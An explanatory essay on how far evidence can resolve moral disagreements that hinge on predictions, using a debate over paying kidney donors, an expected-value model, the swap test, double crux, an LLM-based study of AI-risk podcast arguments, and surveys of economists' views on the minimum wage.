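# Can evidence settle moral disagreements that turn on factual predictions?

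## What are the three phases of a moral argument?

A moral disagreement is a disagreement about what people ought to do, or about how good or bad an action or outcome is. Most moral disagreements are also partly about facts. Arguments over the death penalty are partly about whether it deters murder, and arguments over the minimum wage are partly about how many jobs it eliminates. Evidence can help answer these factual questions, but how far it can settle the whole disagreement depends on how much of the argument is about prediction and what the rest is about.

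One example is a proposal to legalise payment for living kidney donors in response to a shortage of kidneys. In *Paying for Kidneys?*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019) reported that about 95,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney, with an average wait of around four and a half years on dialysis, and that several thousand died each year because they could not find a donor. At the time, paying donors was illegal in every country except Iran.

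Suppose two people, Ann and Ben, discuss the proposal that a public agency pay healthy adults a fixed sum for a kidney and give the organ to the next patient on the list. Ann is for it. She expects thousands of extra transplants a year, and sellers who recover and are glad of the money. Ben expects few extra transplants, because people who now donate a kidney for free would stop, and he expects many sellers to be back in debt within a year. Later Ben says that even if Ann is right about all this, surgeons should not injure a healthy person for money. Ann answers that saving a life outweighs an injury that an adult freely accepts. Ben says that a desperate person does not freely accept anything, and that offering money to a man who is about to lose his home is coercion. Ann replies that an offer is not coercion if the man can turn it down.

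They have had three arguments, and different kinds of consideration bear on each.

The **prediction phase** is the part of a moral argument that concerns what would happen if people took the action. Ann and Ben are in it when they dispute how many transplants there would be and what would happen to the sellers. The evidence that bears on their dispute includes Iran's experience, medical follow-up of past donors, and a trial in one region. *Efficiency-Morality Trade-Offs in Repugnant Transactions*, an earlier experiment by the same three economists, concluded that trials of payment would inform the public debate. A disagreement in this phase is a factual disagreement, meaning a difference in belief about how the world is, was or will be, including what causes what. It may be very hard to resolve, but the number of transplants doesn't depend on what Ann and Ben would like it to be.

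In the **simple-case phase**, people judge uncomplicated cases whose facts they have agreed to stipulate. Suppose a rich woman in good health, fully informed and under no pressure, sells a kidney to buy a boat. She has a month of pain and then recovers completely. A stranger who would have died lives another twenty years. Did anyone do wrong? No study could help answer this, because all the facts are already given. Comparing the case with others does help. If the woman may give the kidney away, and may take good money for dangerous work on an oil rig, then someone who condemns the sale needs to explain what the payment changes. The philosopher Margit Sutrop, borrowing a phrase from Patricia Marino, calls the aim "case consistency", which means judging similar cases similarly. Consistency limits which judgments people can hold together, but it doesn't dictate any one of them, since Ben can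 restore it by condemning the oil rig work as well. If he and Ann still differ at the end, they have a value disagreement, a difference over how good or bad an agreed outcome or action is.

In the **classification phase**, people decide which simple cases a complex outcome belongs with. Ann and Ben agree that a gunman who demands a kidney coerces his victim, and that a company offering a comfortable engineer a bonus to take a dull posting coerces nobody. The debtor whom the agency offers a large sum is like the engineer in that the offer adds to his options and he may refuse it, but like the gunman's victim in that refusing means ruin. Measuring his debts more exactly will not show which resemblance matters. Ann and Ben have to ask what makes the clear cases of coercion objectionable, and whether the debtor's case has that feature too. Bernard Gert's *Moral Disagreement Concerning Abortion*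 (2010) collects everyday examples of the same difficulty, such as whether a person who wears a wig deceives people and when a doctor who stops life-preserving treatment kills. Gert thought that the answers often depend on a society's conventions, and that in new situations there may be no settled convention.

People seldom go through the phases in order, and a single sentence can involve all three. Ben might say, "The market would exploit the poor." This is partly a prediction that most sellers would be poor and would come out of the deal badly. It may also be a classification, if Ben means that a bargain can count as exploitation even when both sides gain, because one side accepts terms that nobody with a decent income would consider. It also includes a judgment about plain cases, that exploitation is bad enough to forbid even when the alternative is a death on the waiting list. Ann can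 reject any one of these and accept the other two. If she produces a study showing that sellers' incomes rose, she has answered the prediction, but Ben, who had the unequal terms in mind, will feel that she has missed the point.

There is some evidence about which parts people leave out when they talk. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a group of language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and evaluations. Speakers stated 91% of their factual premises and 95% of their forecasts outright, but left about 40% of the definitions and 43% of the evaluations unsaid. These figures all come from one podcast, and they depend on the software's inferences, since it identified unsaid premises by working out what an argument needed to be coherent. Two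 human coders checked a sample. The figures do fit the kidney case, where a listener hears the prediction and has to guess at much of the rest.

### Probability times value

A simple model shows how the phases combine into a verdict, a person's overall judgment that an action should or should not be done. List the possible outcomes of the action. Multiply the probability of each outcome by its value, and add up the results:

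V(A) = Σ p(o | A) × v(o)

Here A is the action, o is an outcome, p(o | A) is the probability of that outcome if people take the action, and v(o) is how good or bad the outcome is. The probabilities come from the prediction phase, and the values come from the other two phases. Classification determines which simple cases an outcome contains, and the simple-case judgments determine how much weight each case gets.

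To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that legal payment can only turn out well (many transplants, healthy sellers) or badly (few transplants, ruined sellers), and that present law has a value of zero. The numbers are invented.

| | Chance that it turns out well | Value if well | Value if badly | Value of the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% | +10 | −10 | +6 |
| Ben, if he differs only in prediction | 30% | +10 | −10 | −4 |
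| Ben, if he differs only in classification | 80% | −2 | −22 | −6 |

The two versions of Ben give the same verdict and might use the same words. If the first Ben adopted Ann's probabilities but kept his own values (the swap test), he would agree with her verdict. The second Ben already shares her probabilities. He takes 12 points off every outcome because he counts each purchase as coercion, and he would oppose the proposal even if he were certain it would turn out well, since the best outcome is worth −2 to him. Ann may agree that coercion on that scale would deserve a 12-point deduction, but she doesn't think there would be any coercion.

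A drawback that is present in every outcome can be treated as a fixed term, as Elias and colleagues do in their survey of 2,666 American residents. They write a person's support for a new system as U = Π + γQ, where Q is the number of extra transplants, γ is the value the person places on each one, and Π is the value the person places on the arrangement itself, whatever its results. Someone who dislikes the arrangement but values transplants switches from opposing the system to supporting it when Q reaches −Π/γ. If Π is −12 and each thousand transplants is worth 2, the switch happens at six thousand extra transplants.

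People respond to how payment is arranged as well as to its effect on supply. Support was about 15 percentage points lower at every level of supply when the organ's recipient would pay instead of a public agency, mainly because respondents thought this was unfair to patients. In the earlier experiment, the median respondent accepted public payment if it raised the kidney supply by six percentage points, but private payment only if it raised the supply by thirty. Those thresholds seem unreliable, though, because in the late 2017 survey of 2,666 residents, an average of 57% across all the arrangements favoured payment even with no gain in transplants.

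The model fits some people badly. About 21% of the respondents in the 2017 survey opposed payment at every gain it offered, even when every patient who needed a kidney would get one. Another 46% favoured payment at every level, and 18% switched from opposing to favouring it as the gain grew. The formula can represent the steadfast opponents with an enormous negative Π, but this would misdescribe many of them. A person who believes that selling organs violates human dignity denies that the violation can be weighed against gains at all. An infinite penalty doesn't help either, because some people sell kidneys illegally under the present ban, so the ban would also come out infinitely bad and the model could no longer rank the two policies. The model also fails to fit someone who would refuse to coerce one seller even to stop a gangster from coercing two others, because it adds up coercions and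 so favours the smaller number.

The survey doesn't show that all of the 21% are people of this sort. Elias and colleagues did find that respondents with more deontological views, on which some acts are wrong in themselves, were more likely to oppose payment regardless of the gain. But the survey varied the number of transplants and the terms of payment, and left respondents to guess what would happen to the sellers. Someone who expected the sellers to suffer terribly could reject every gain on offer for reasons that fit the model.

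The formula also treats probability and value as separate, but people may not keep them apart. A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, repeats the old point that values can shape how a person interprets the evidence. Gert similarly suspected that people with a more hopeful view of human nature also tend to value freedom more highly. The formula still works if probability and value are linked in this way, but it becomes harder to tell which of them explains a given verdict.

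### Fact and value

The older way of dividing a moral argument has two parts. It usually starts from a paragraph by the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, which Charles Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, locates at the end of section 3.1.1 of the *Treatise of Human Nature*. In that paragraph, reprinted as *An Observation which may be found of some importance*, Hume remarked that writers on morality spend some time saying what is and is not the case, then suddenly start saying what ought and ought not to be. The change is easy to miss, and Hume thought it needed an explanation because "ought" expresses a new relation. Nobody can deduce "the law ought to allow payment" from "payment would save five thousand lives a year" without a further premise, such as that the law ought to allow whatever saves the most lives. Ben can accept the figure and deny the premise, but for anyone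 who accepts the premise, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the figure.

Two centuries later, the American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson (1908–1979) used the gap to explain how people argue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains that he distinguished disagreement in belief, where two people hold beliefs that cannot both be true, from disagreement in attitude, where their wants, plans or other leanings for and against things cannot all be satisfied. For example, John and his mother agree that football is dangerous, but he wants to play and she does not want him to. The two kinds of disagreement usually occur together. When a union and a company argue about wages, they may dispute how far the cost of living has risen and what the company can afford, and they also want different things.

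Stevenson's essay "The Nature of Ethical Disagreement", as summarized in Oxford University Press's *Chapter 10 Chapter Summary*, makes two claims about the mixture. The first is that attitudes decide which beliefs are relevant. For example, Elias and colleagues cite an estimate that each kidney transplant saves between $150,000 and $200,000 in direct costs, mostly to Medicare, the American public health insurer. This is a strong point for Ann to someone who cares about public budgets, but it is irrelevant to someone who thinks the sale of organs degrades everyone involved, and correcting the estimate wouldn't change that person's view. The second claim is that people may agree on all the facts and still disagree. Stevenson's 1944 book *Ethics and Language* concluded that some ethical disputes may have no rational resolution. Yale denied him tenure, apparently for that reason and because the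 atrocities of the war were on everyone's mind.

Stevenson combined these claims with emotivism, the theory that people use moral sentences more to express attitudes than to describe anything. But one can accept the distinction without accepting emotivism. Tersman (2022) points out that moral realists can treat moral disagreement as a conflict of belief like any other. A realist can still separate beliefs about what a policy would cause from beliefs about whether its effects are good. Gert, whose theory rests on what rational people would accept, also held that people who agree on all the facts sometimes still have a genuine moral disagreement.

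Gert's example is the choice between motorway speed limits of 100, 110 and 120 kilometres per hour. If every extra ten kilometres per hour caused 10,000 more deaths a year, all informed and rational people would choose the lowest limit. If the fastest limit turned out to be the safest, they would all choose that. Somewhere between these extremes, they would disagree because they rank lives against freedom differently. So facts can end a dispute without resolving the underlying disagreement about values. This fits Stevenson's account, in which an ethical issue is over once attitudes agree, even if some beliefs remain in dispute. If payment turned out to reduce the number of transplants and ruin the sellers, Ann would join Ben in opposing it, though they could still disagree about coercion.

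The third phase is added to deal with this remaining dispute, which is about how to classify the payment. "Paying him is coercion" is phrased like a factual claim, but Ann and Ben can agree on everything the debtor knows, owes and chooses and still disagree about it. Their dispute doesn't seem to be a clash of basic values either, since both detest coercion, perhaps equally. Stevenson could correctly say that their attitudes to the payment differ, but that wouldn't help them work out what to discuss next. If they see that they are classifying the payment, they can go back to the cases of the gunman and the engineer.

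Other writers also add a further category, but they define it differently. Gert has one category for the interpretation of moral rules and another for the question of whom the rules protect. Koçak and colleagues use definitions. The forum post *Four Types of Disagreement* lists facts, values, strategy and labels. It dismisses most arguments over labels as a waste of time, though "is a fetus a person" probably involves a real question about values. It recommends avoiding the loaded word for a while. If Ann and Ben stop using "coercion" and have nothing left to argue about, they were arguing about a word. More likely, Ben will still think something is badly wrong with the offer to the debtor. Words like "coercion" and "exploitation", which philosophers call thick concepts, both describe and condemn, so a dispute over whether one applies is seldom only about usage.

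The three phases help sort arguments, but the boundaries between them are not sharp. One pair that Koçak and colleagues compared was Kuyda, the founder of a company that makes companion chatbots, and the neuroscientist Huberman. Huberman did not contest the measured fall in loneliness among people who use such chatbots, but he doubted whether relief from an artificial partner counts as the good that the measurements were supposed to capture. Koçak and colleagues classed this as a difference in values. It fits at least as well under classification, since both speakers value human connection but disagree about what counts as human connection. In either case, another survey of lonely people would not settle their disagreement.

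## How can one tell which phase a disagreement lies in?

Ann supports paying kidney donors and Ben opposes it, but they may not know whether they disagree because of their predictions or their values. One way to find out is the swap test, in which each adopts the other's predictions and keeps their own values. If Ann would oppose payment after adopting Ben's predictions, the difference in their predictions is enough to explain why she disagrees with him. If Ben would still oppose payment after adopting Ann's predictions, he has some other reason for opposing it.

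In the earlier table, Ben differed from Ann in one respect at a time. Suppose now that he differs in two. Ann gives the market a 0.7 chance of success and values success at +10 and failure at −10. Ben gives it a 0.4 chance. He also values failure at −10, but he values success at only +4, because even a market with many transplants and healthy sellers would seem to him partly coercive. Present law again has a value of zero.

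Ann: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = +4

Ben: 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × (−10) = −4.4

Ann therefore supports the proposal and Ben opposes it. The table adds the two swaps.

| | With Ann's values | With Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| With Ann's forecast (0.7) | +4 | −0.2 |
| With Ben's forecast (0.4) | −2 | −4.4 |

Ann would oppose the market if she accepted Ben's forecast, but Ben would still oppose it, though only just, if he accepted Ann's. The test therefore gives different answers for the two of them. Good evidence that Ben's forecast was right would end their argument over the proposal, while good evidence that Ann's was right would not.

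### Thresholds

Ben comes so close to zero that a forecast slightly more hopeful than Ann's would win him over. To see how much more hopeful, let success be worth G and failure −L, and let p be the chance of success. The proposal is worth pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when

p > L / (G + L)

Ann's threshold is 10/20, or 0.5, and Ben's is 10/14, or about 0.714. Suppose that a regional trial brings them to the same estimate. If that estimate is 0.8, the proposal is worth +6 to Ann and +1.2 to Ben, and they both support it. If it is 0.3, they both oppose it. Either result ends their dispute over the verdict, although Ben still thinks less of a successful market than Ann does. But if the estimate is 0.6, the proposal is worth +2 to Ann and −1.6 to Ben, so she votes for it and he votes against it even though they agree completely about the facts.

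The distance between the thresholds depends on how far apart the values are. If Ben valued success at +9, his threshold would be about 0.526, and the difference would matter only if the trial put the probability of success between the two thresholds. In the earlier table, Ben valued even the best outcome at −2, which gives him a threshold of 1.1, and no probability can be that high.

Ann and Ben might still disagree even if they replaced a chance of 0.6, which reflects their ignorance, with certainty about how the market would turn out. In a model with two outcomes, certainty would put them at 0 or 1, and they would agree if both thought one outcome better than present law and the other worse. But real policies also have middling outcomes. If everyone knew that the market would save two thousand patients a year and leave a few hundred sellers in chronic pain, Ann might value that at +3 and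 Ben at −2. People also usually have to decide before they can be close to certain.

### How much of a disagreement is factual?

Ann's +4 and Ben's −4.4 differ by 8.4 points, and it seems one should be able to say what percentage of that gap comes from their forecasts.

Replacing Ann's forecast with Ben's lowers the value from +4 to −2, so the forecasts account for 6.0 points and the values account for the remaining 2.4. Replacing Ann's values first lowers it from +4 to −0.2, and then replacing her forecast lowers it to −4.4, so forecasts and values account for 4.2 points each. Both calculations are correct, but the disagreement is 71% factual on the first and 50% factual on the second.

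The answers differ because a forecast matters more to someone who sees a larger gap between success and failure. That gap is 20 points for Ann and 14 for Ben, so a difference of 0.3 in probability is worth 6.0 points to her and 4.2 to him. The remaining 1.8 points exist only because Ann and Ben differ in both their forecasts and their values. One could split these points evenly and report that the forecasts account for 5.1 points, but the disagreement doesn't require an even split. Economists face the same ambiguity when they divide a wage gap into a part due to workers' schooling and a part due to what employers pay for schooling.

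So a claim that some moral dispute is "mostly factual" is incomplete unless the speaker says whose values are held fixed. The thresholds don't have this problem, and they are more useful because they specify what the evidence would have to show for the verdicts to match.

A value can also have a prediction hidden in it. Ben may put success at +4 because he expects that, once kidneys have a price, lenders will press their debtors to sell. Ann and Ben should list that pressure as a separate outcome with its own probability. Before they swap anything, they need to describe what "success" includes. The more fully they do so, the more of their apparent difference in values may turn out to be a difference in prediction.

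Swapping forecasts also does not separate the simple-case phase from the classification phase, but a second swap can help. Ben can consider how he would value a successful market if he were convinced that offering money to a debtor is not coercion. If he would then put it at +10, he and Ann disagree about classification. If he would stay at +4, he probably judges the simple cases differently. He can check this by reconsidering the rich woman who sells a kidney to buy a boat. If he condemns that sale too, coercion is not his main objection.

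### Asking people what would change their minds

Hardly anyone comes to an argument with numbers like these, but people can do something similar in conversation using "double crux". The Center for Applied Rationality, an American nonprofit, developed the technique for its workshops on reasoning. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's verdict or forecast on the disputed matter, and a double crux is one that would do this for both people.

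The first step of the procedure in Sabien's *Double Crux* is to make the disagreement specific by defining terms and picking test cases. Each person then lists the beliefs their own view depends on, and the two compare lists to find a belief that they disagree about and that matters to both. They imagine that belief turning out true, then false, notice any reluctance to accept what follows, and repeat the process if necessary. In Sabien's example, two people who disagree about school uniforms succeed when they agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and should not if they don't. They may still disagree about whether uniforms prevent bullying, but they now know to look for evidence on that question.

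The first step is easy to skip. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst in the 1950s. Kent's colleagues had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but he found that they meant anything from 20% to 80%. If Ann and Ben agreed that success was a serious possibility, both of their thresholds would fall within that range.

Their case also shows why a double crux can be hard to find. Ann's crux is whether the chance of success is above 0.5, and Ben's is whether it is above 0.714. A trial would work as a double crux if a good result would put both of them above 0.714 and a bad result would put both below 0.5. If the best possible result would leave them both at 0.65, they would still disagree after seeing it, because 0.65 is above Ann's threshold but below Ben's. Other people have no single crux. Someone might support the market because patients would live, sellers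 would gain and dialysis is expensive, and still support it if any one of these turned out to be false. It would be more useful to ask such a person how much each reason matters than to look for one that decides everything.

Sabien reasons that if two moral, intelligent people who can reason maturely disagree, they must have different underlying beliefs, since otherwise they would already agree. This is reasonable if "beliefs" includes moral principles, which Sabien allows as cruxes, but wrong if it means only beliefs about how the world works, as the example of Ben with Ann's forecast shows. Two people who expect every dispute to rest on a checkable fact may keep looking for one that doesn't exist. Sabien also acknowledges that the method has had no formal study.

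A bigger problem is that people can be wrong about what would change their minds. Sabien mentions that two people may check their crux and find that one of them hasn't changed their verdict. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Is That Your True Rejection?* gives the example of an investor who tells a founder, "If only your sales were growing a little faster!" The founder may raise sales and still get no money. The investor needn't be lying, since people often name the first respectable reason that occurs to them. *Four Types of Disagreement* suggests that the reason is so often factual because it is more comfortable to argue about something that seems objective than to admit to caring about different things.

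Survey research gives some idea of how inaccurate such reports can be. In 2017, a pollster asked 575 registered voters in Alabama whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support Roy Moore, a Senate candidate, and 29% said more likely. Graham and Coppock (2021) argue in *Asking About Attitude Change* that such answers mostly don't describe a change. People asked how something changed their view tend to report the view itself, so the Moore supporters were saying that they supported him anyway. In Graham and Coppock's experiments, letting people state their overall opinion first substantially reduced exaggerated reports of change.

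They recommend asking people separately what they think now and what they would think if they did not have the information. When they compared both methods with randomised experiments, this one came much closer to the true effect than the usual question did, though people were still sometimes wrong about what they would have thought. *Errata*, a later list of four corrections to the article, leaves its conclusions unchanged, including that the usual question gets the direction of an effect wrong far more often. In the swap test, then, "Would it change your mind if few sellers regretted it?" is a poor question to put to Ben. It would be better to ask him to suppose that few sellers regret it and say whether the law should allow payment, then to suppose that many do and answer again. His answers would still show only what he believes about himself.

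Moral judgments seem to shift mostly without any reported change of mind. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* followed people's ratings of moral scenarios over three rounds. About 16% of participants said that thinking or talking had changed their mind about at least one scenario, but some of them had not changed their ratings. The others accounted for only about a sixth of all the rating shifts between rounds.

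People can also give reasons for views they never held. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey of moral opinions and used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers. As many as 69% failed to notice at least one of the reversals, and participants often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. If Ben could be led to defend payment in this way, the reasons he gives for opposing it may not be what keeps him opposed. This is a good reason to look at what people do when their factual beliefs change, rather than rely on their predictions.

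### Sorting other people's arguments

A bystander usually can't question the parties. In a study of AI arguments (posted December 2025, revised September 2026), Koçak and colleagues tried to identify the phase of each disagreement from transcripts alone. Of their five types of premise, current facts, forecasts and causal claims belong to the prediction phase. Definitions mostly belong to classification, and evaluations may belong to either of the other two phases.

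The transcripts came from episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Many of the guests were AI researchers or company heads. Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, then separately extracted each guest's conclusions and premises, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their outputs and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions, typically with four to seven premises each.

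For three debates, the researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs on existential risk, 2,358 on jobs and 1,030 on human relationships. Most of these speakers had never argued with each other. For each pair, the models worked through three questions:

1. Could one person hold both conclusions? If so, the pair does not disagree.
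2. If not, which premises contradict each other?
3. Which of these contradictions would disappear if the speakers settled another one?

A "root divergence" is a contradiction that does not depend on any other. The third question resembles the swap test, except that it asks about the speakers' premises instead of their verdicts, and a model answers on their behalf.

One pair was Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks fears of catastrophe are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable. The models found seven contradictions between them, of which three were roots. They disagreed about whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could contain rogue ones, and whether the historical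 pattern of inventing countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt. The other four, including one about whether AI is more like a jet engine or a perpetual motion machine, depended on the first root.

For each of the three debates, the table gives each type's share of the root divergences, followed in brackets by its share of the premises. The bracketed figure is roughly the share of root divergences one would expect if people disagreed about every type equally often. The exception is the 33.4% for evaluations in the companionship debate, which is a share of all divergences.

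| Debate | Causal claims | Forecasts | Current facts | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 40.1% (28.6%) | 25.7% (10.7%) | 19.0% (38.6%) | 11.1% (16.6%) |
| Jobs | 37.8% (29.0%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.7% (15.8%) |
| AI companionship | 42.3% (24.0%) | 10.7% (12.1%) | 6.9% (34.2%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

Speakers talked a lot about current facts but seldom contradicted each other about them. On existential risk and jobs, they disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what. In the debate over whether AI companions are good for human relationships, evaluations and definitions each accounted for a larger share of the disagreement than of the premises, by 7.8 and 3.7 percentage points respectively. Neither difference is statistically significant, since there were only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions to compare. That debate also contained much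 less direct disagreement, as many of the supposed opponents were talking about different things. The two conclusions were incompatible in only 26% of the pairs on companionship, compared with 82% on existential risk.

About 85% of the roots on existential risk and 93% of those on jobs belong to the prediction phase, if one counts causal claims, forecasts and current facts together. Even so, agreement on the facts might leave much of the conflict over policy in place. The percentages count every root equally, but a single difference in values was enough to keep Ben opposed under Ann's forecast. Many of the conclusions about existential risk, such as "these risks are manageable" and "control is impossible in the long run", are also predictions themselves, so it is not surprising that the premises behind them are too. People who agreed on the danger might still disagree about how much governments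 should slow AI development in response.

The comparison of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with the investor Ray Dalio supports this suspicion. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Altman concluded that the transition is no cause for concern, while Dalio concluded that governments should treat it as an emergency, which is much closer to a verdict about what to do. Two of the four roots of their disagreement were causal: whether the gains will be widely shared, and whether displaced workers will recover without new policy. The other two were evaluative, including whether a change that is good on average calls for urgent action on behalf of the people it harms. A single pair proves little, but this split is what one would expect if values matter more once people argue about action.

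Koçak and colleagues consider the objection that speakers leave their values unsaid, so anyone analyzing transcripts will mistake silence for agreement. They reply that their method reconstructs unstated premises, which can count as divergences like any others. They also point to a months-long collaboration between forecasters with opposing views on AI risk. The participants had ample opportunity to bring up unstated values, but the collaboration also traced their disagreement mainly to forecasts and causal models.

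The first reply is only partly convincing. The models fill a gap with whatever premise would make the argument coherent, and a very common value is often enough. "Extinction is bad" completes almost any argument about extinction, and both sides accept it. One speaker might accept a small risk of extinction to cure diseases sooner while another would not, and the transcript may not show this difference. The second reply is better evidence because it doesn't depend on models to fill in what people left out, though it concerns only existential risk.

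The classification of disagreements is also somewhat noisy. When the first two models found the same contradiction, they agreed on its type between 83% and 87% of the time. The two human coders accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check how disagreements were classified. The broad contrast between jobs and companionship probably holds despite errors of this size, but a difference of a few percentage points is not reliable.

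### Separating facts from values in conversation

A language model can also do the sorting while the person is there to answer questions. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a University of Oxford prototype that lets a user argue with a language model about subjects such as abortion, immigration and war. In the paper, "radical" disagreements are intense, polarised ones that people have become reluctant to discuss. Philosophers often use the phrase differently, for moral disagreements that would persist among fully informed, unbiased and careful people.

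The user first picks a topic and narrows it to a concrete question. A model then draws out the user's main belief, the reasons for it and how strongly the user holds it, and writes a summary for the user to confirm or correct. Another model uses this summary to prepare an opposing position, including its values, non-negotiable commitments and main reason for rejecting the user's view. Preparing the position in advance makes the opponent less likely to drift towards the user's wording or give in too easily. The argument follows, and then an analysis of where the two positions agreed and differed.

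The model's instructions for the argument are to identify where the positions diverge, and in particular to separate empirical disputes about whether X causes Y from conflicts over which moral commitments should come first. The model is also instructed to explore the user's factual claims conditionally, without necessarily disputing them. If Ben said that most sellers would regret the operation, the model could ask whether he would accept payment if most of them did not. This is the swap test, and its weakness is again that Ben may not know the answer.

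The prototype cannot search for evidence, so it couldn't look up how sellers in Iran have fared if Ben's objection turned out to depend on sellers' regret. The division into empirical disputes and value conflicts also has no obvious step for deciding which kind a disagreement is. If Ben says that the offer is coercive, the model might treat this as a claim about sellers' circumstances or as a basic commitment, and either reading could send the conversation in the wrong direction.

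Hohnen-Ford and colleagues want users to better understand their own values and the opposing ones, and don't measure success by agreement. Sixteen experts tried the CONSIDER prototype in February 2026, and several risks came up in the discussion. Users may treat the exchange as a contest or become more entrenched. With repeated use, they may also adopt the software's description of their values as their own, in which case the sorting would partly reflect the software's wording. The team has not yet tested whether using CONSIDER gives people a better idea of where they disagree.

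## How much moral disagreement rests on different beliefs about the facts?

If most people who disagree about a policy differed only in their predictions, as Ann and one version of Ben do, good evidence would end most of their disputes. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, the American economist Milton Friedman (1966) tentatively judged that disinterested citizens in the Western world, and especially in the United States, disagreed about economic policy mainly because they predicted different consequences. He thought progress in economics could in principle remove these differences, unlike differences in basic values, "about which men can ultimately only fight".

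Friedman's example was the minimum wage. He thought both sides wanted workers to earn a living wage but disagreed about the effects of a legal minimum. Supporters predicted that it would reduce poverty by raising low wages without eliminating many jobs, while opponents predicted that it would increase poverty because employers would hire fewer people. Friedman qualified his claim. By "disinterested" he excluded people such as the restaurant owner who would have to pay the higher wage, and by "in principle" he allowed that the evidence might never arrive. He granted that people who agreed about the economic effects might still disagree about the political or social ones. He also pointed out that his judgment was itself a factual claim that evidence could overturn.

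### Asking the economists

Specialists are a good group for testing the claim because they have read the relevant studies. For *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (1998), Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba surveyed labour economists and public economists (who study taxes and public spending) at 40 leading American research universities in the summer of 1996. They received replies from 65 labour economists and 69 public economists. Each respondent rated their support for several policies from 0 to 100 and gave best estimates of quantities relevant to those policies. Each also answered four questions about values: two on redistributing income, one on equity versus efficiency, and one on individual versus social responsibility.

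One of the policies was a rise in the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.15 an hour. The economists also estimated how much a 10% rise would change teenage employment. The median answer was a fall of 1%, and the middle half of the answers ran from no change to a fall of 3%. On Friedman's account, the economists who expected larger job losses should have been the ones opposing the rise, but they were barely more opposed than the others. Predicting no loss rather than a 3% loss was associated with only about 3.5 points more support, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference in values between the average Democratic and the average Republican labour economist was associated with a difference in support of about 30 points.

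The table gives the percentage of the variation in support that the economists' answers account for statistically. The first two policies and affirmative action come from the labour survey, and the other three from the public economics survey.

| Policy | Estimates alone | Values alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 2.5% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Raise welfare benefits for poor families | 3.7% | 47.1% | 51.3% |
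| End a federal affirmative action programme | 19.7% | 28.4% | 36.3% |
| Expand tax-favoured retirement accounts | 17.8% | 18.6% | 31.3% |
| Fund schools from state instead of local taxes | 23.7% | 11.0% | 26.6% |
| Replace part of Social Security with private accounts | 8.8% | 2.2% | 10.1% |

For most of the policies in the two surveys, economists' values predicted their support much better than their estimates did. The typical correlation between a value answer and a policy position was 0.53 among labour economists and 0.35 among public economists. The typical correlation between an estimate and a policy position was 0.18 and 0.13 respectively, and it hardly rose when Fuchs and colleagues included only the pairs of estimates and policies that economic theory connects. School funding was an exception. Economists who thought that state funding would raise test scores favoured it, and their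 values added little to the prediction, perhaps because few people have a moral stake in which level of government pays for schools.

Fuchs got a similar result in an earlier survey of 50 leading health economists. They largely agreed about what determines health and health spending but disagreed widely about health policy, and their few factual differences did not seem to contribute to their disagreements about policy.

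These numbers don't measure how much of the disagreement is factual, although they seem to count against Friedman. Teenage employment is only one consequence of a higher minimum wage, and two economists who agree about it may still disagree about how prices would change or which families would gain. Both sets of answers together left unexplained about half the variation in support for the minimum wage and about 90% of the variation in support for the private accounts. Some of that remainder may come from predictions that nobody asked about. The comparison also favours values because the values score combined four related questions, which averages out some of the noise in any one answer, while the minimum-wage estimate was a single number that respondents could interpret in different ways.

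Answers to the values questions may also depend on predictions. Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that someone's view of redistribution may depend on what they think it does to crime, family stability or political harmony. One pair of their questions partly tests for this. They asked whether the federal government should redistribute more or less income, then asked again on the assumption that it could do so without distorting anyone's incentives. Average support rose by about 12 points among the labour economists and 16 among the public economists, so the first answers depended partly on predictions about incentives. But the economists disagreed about as much as before. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of answers, went from 23 to 26 among the labour economists and from 21 to 19 among the public economists. Different beliefs about how much redistribution distorts incentives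 were therefore not the main reason they disagreed about it.

Thresholds could explain why the job-loss estimates mattered so little. The proposed rise was about 21%, so the middle half of the estimates implied a loss of between zero and roughly 6% of teenage jobs. An economist who cares most about the pay of poor workers might accept a 6% loss, and one who objects to the government setting wages might oppose the rise even if nobody lost a job. Estimates within this range would give neither of them a reason to change sides.

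Economists' estimates have changed since then. *Consensus among economists 2020* (Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez, 2021) compared surveys of members of the American Economic Association over three decades. The proportion who agreed without reservation that a minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers fell from 62.8% in 1990 to 45.6% in 2000, 40.0% in 2011 and 29.8% in 2020–21. In the latest survey, another 35.1% agreed with provisos and 35.0% disagreed. Over the same period, the proportion who agreed without reservation that incomes in the United States should be more equal rose from 41.1% to 65.2%. The factual and moral answers changed together, but the surveys did not follow the same individuals, so they don't show whether one change caused the other.

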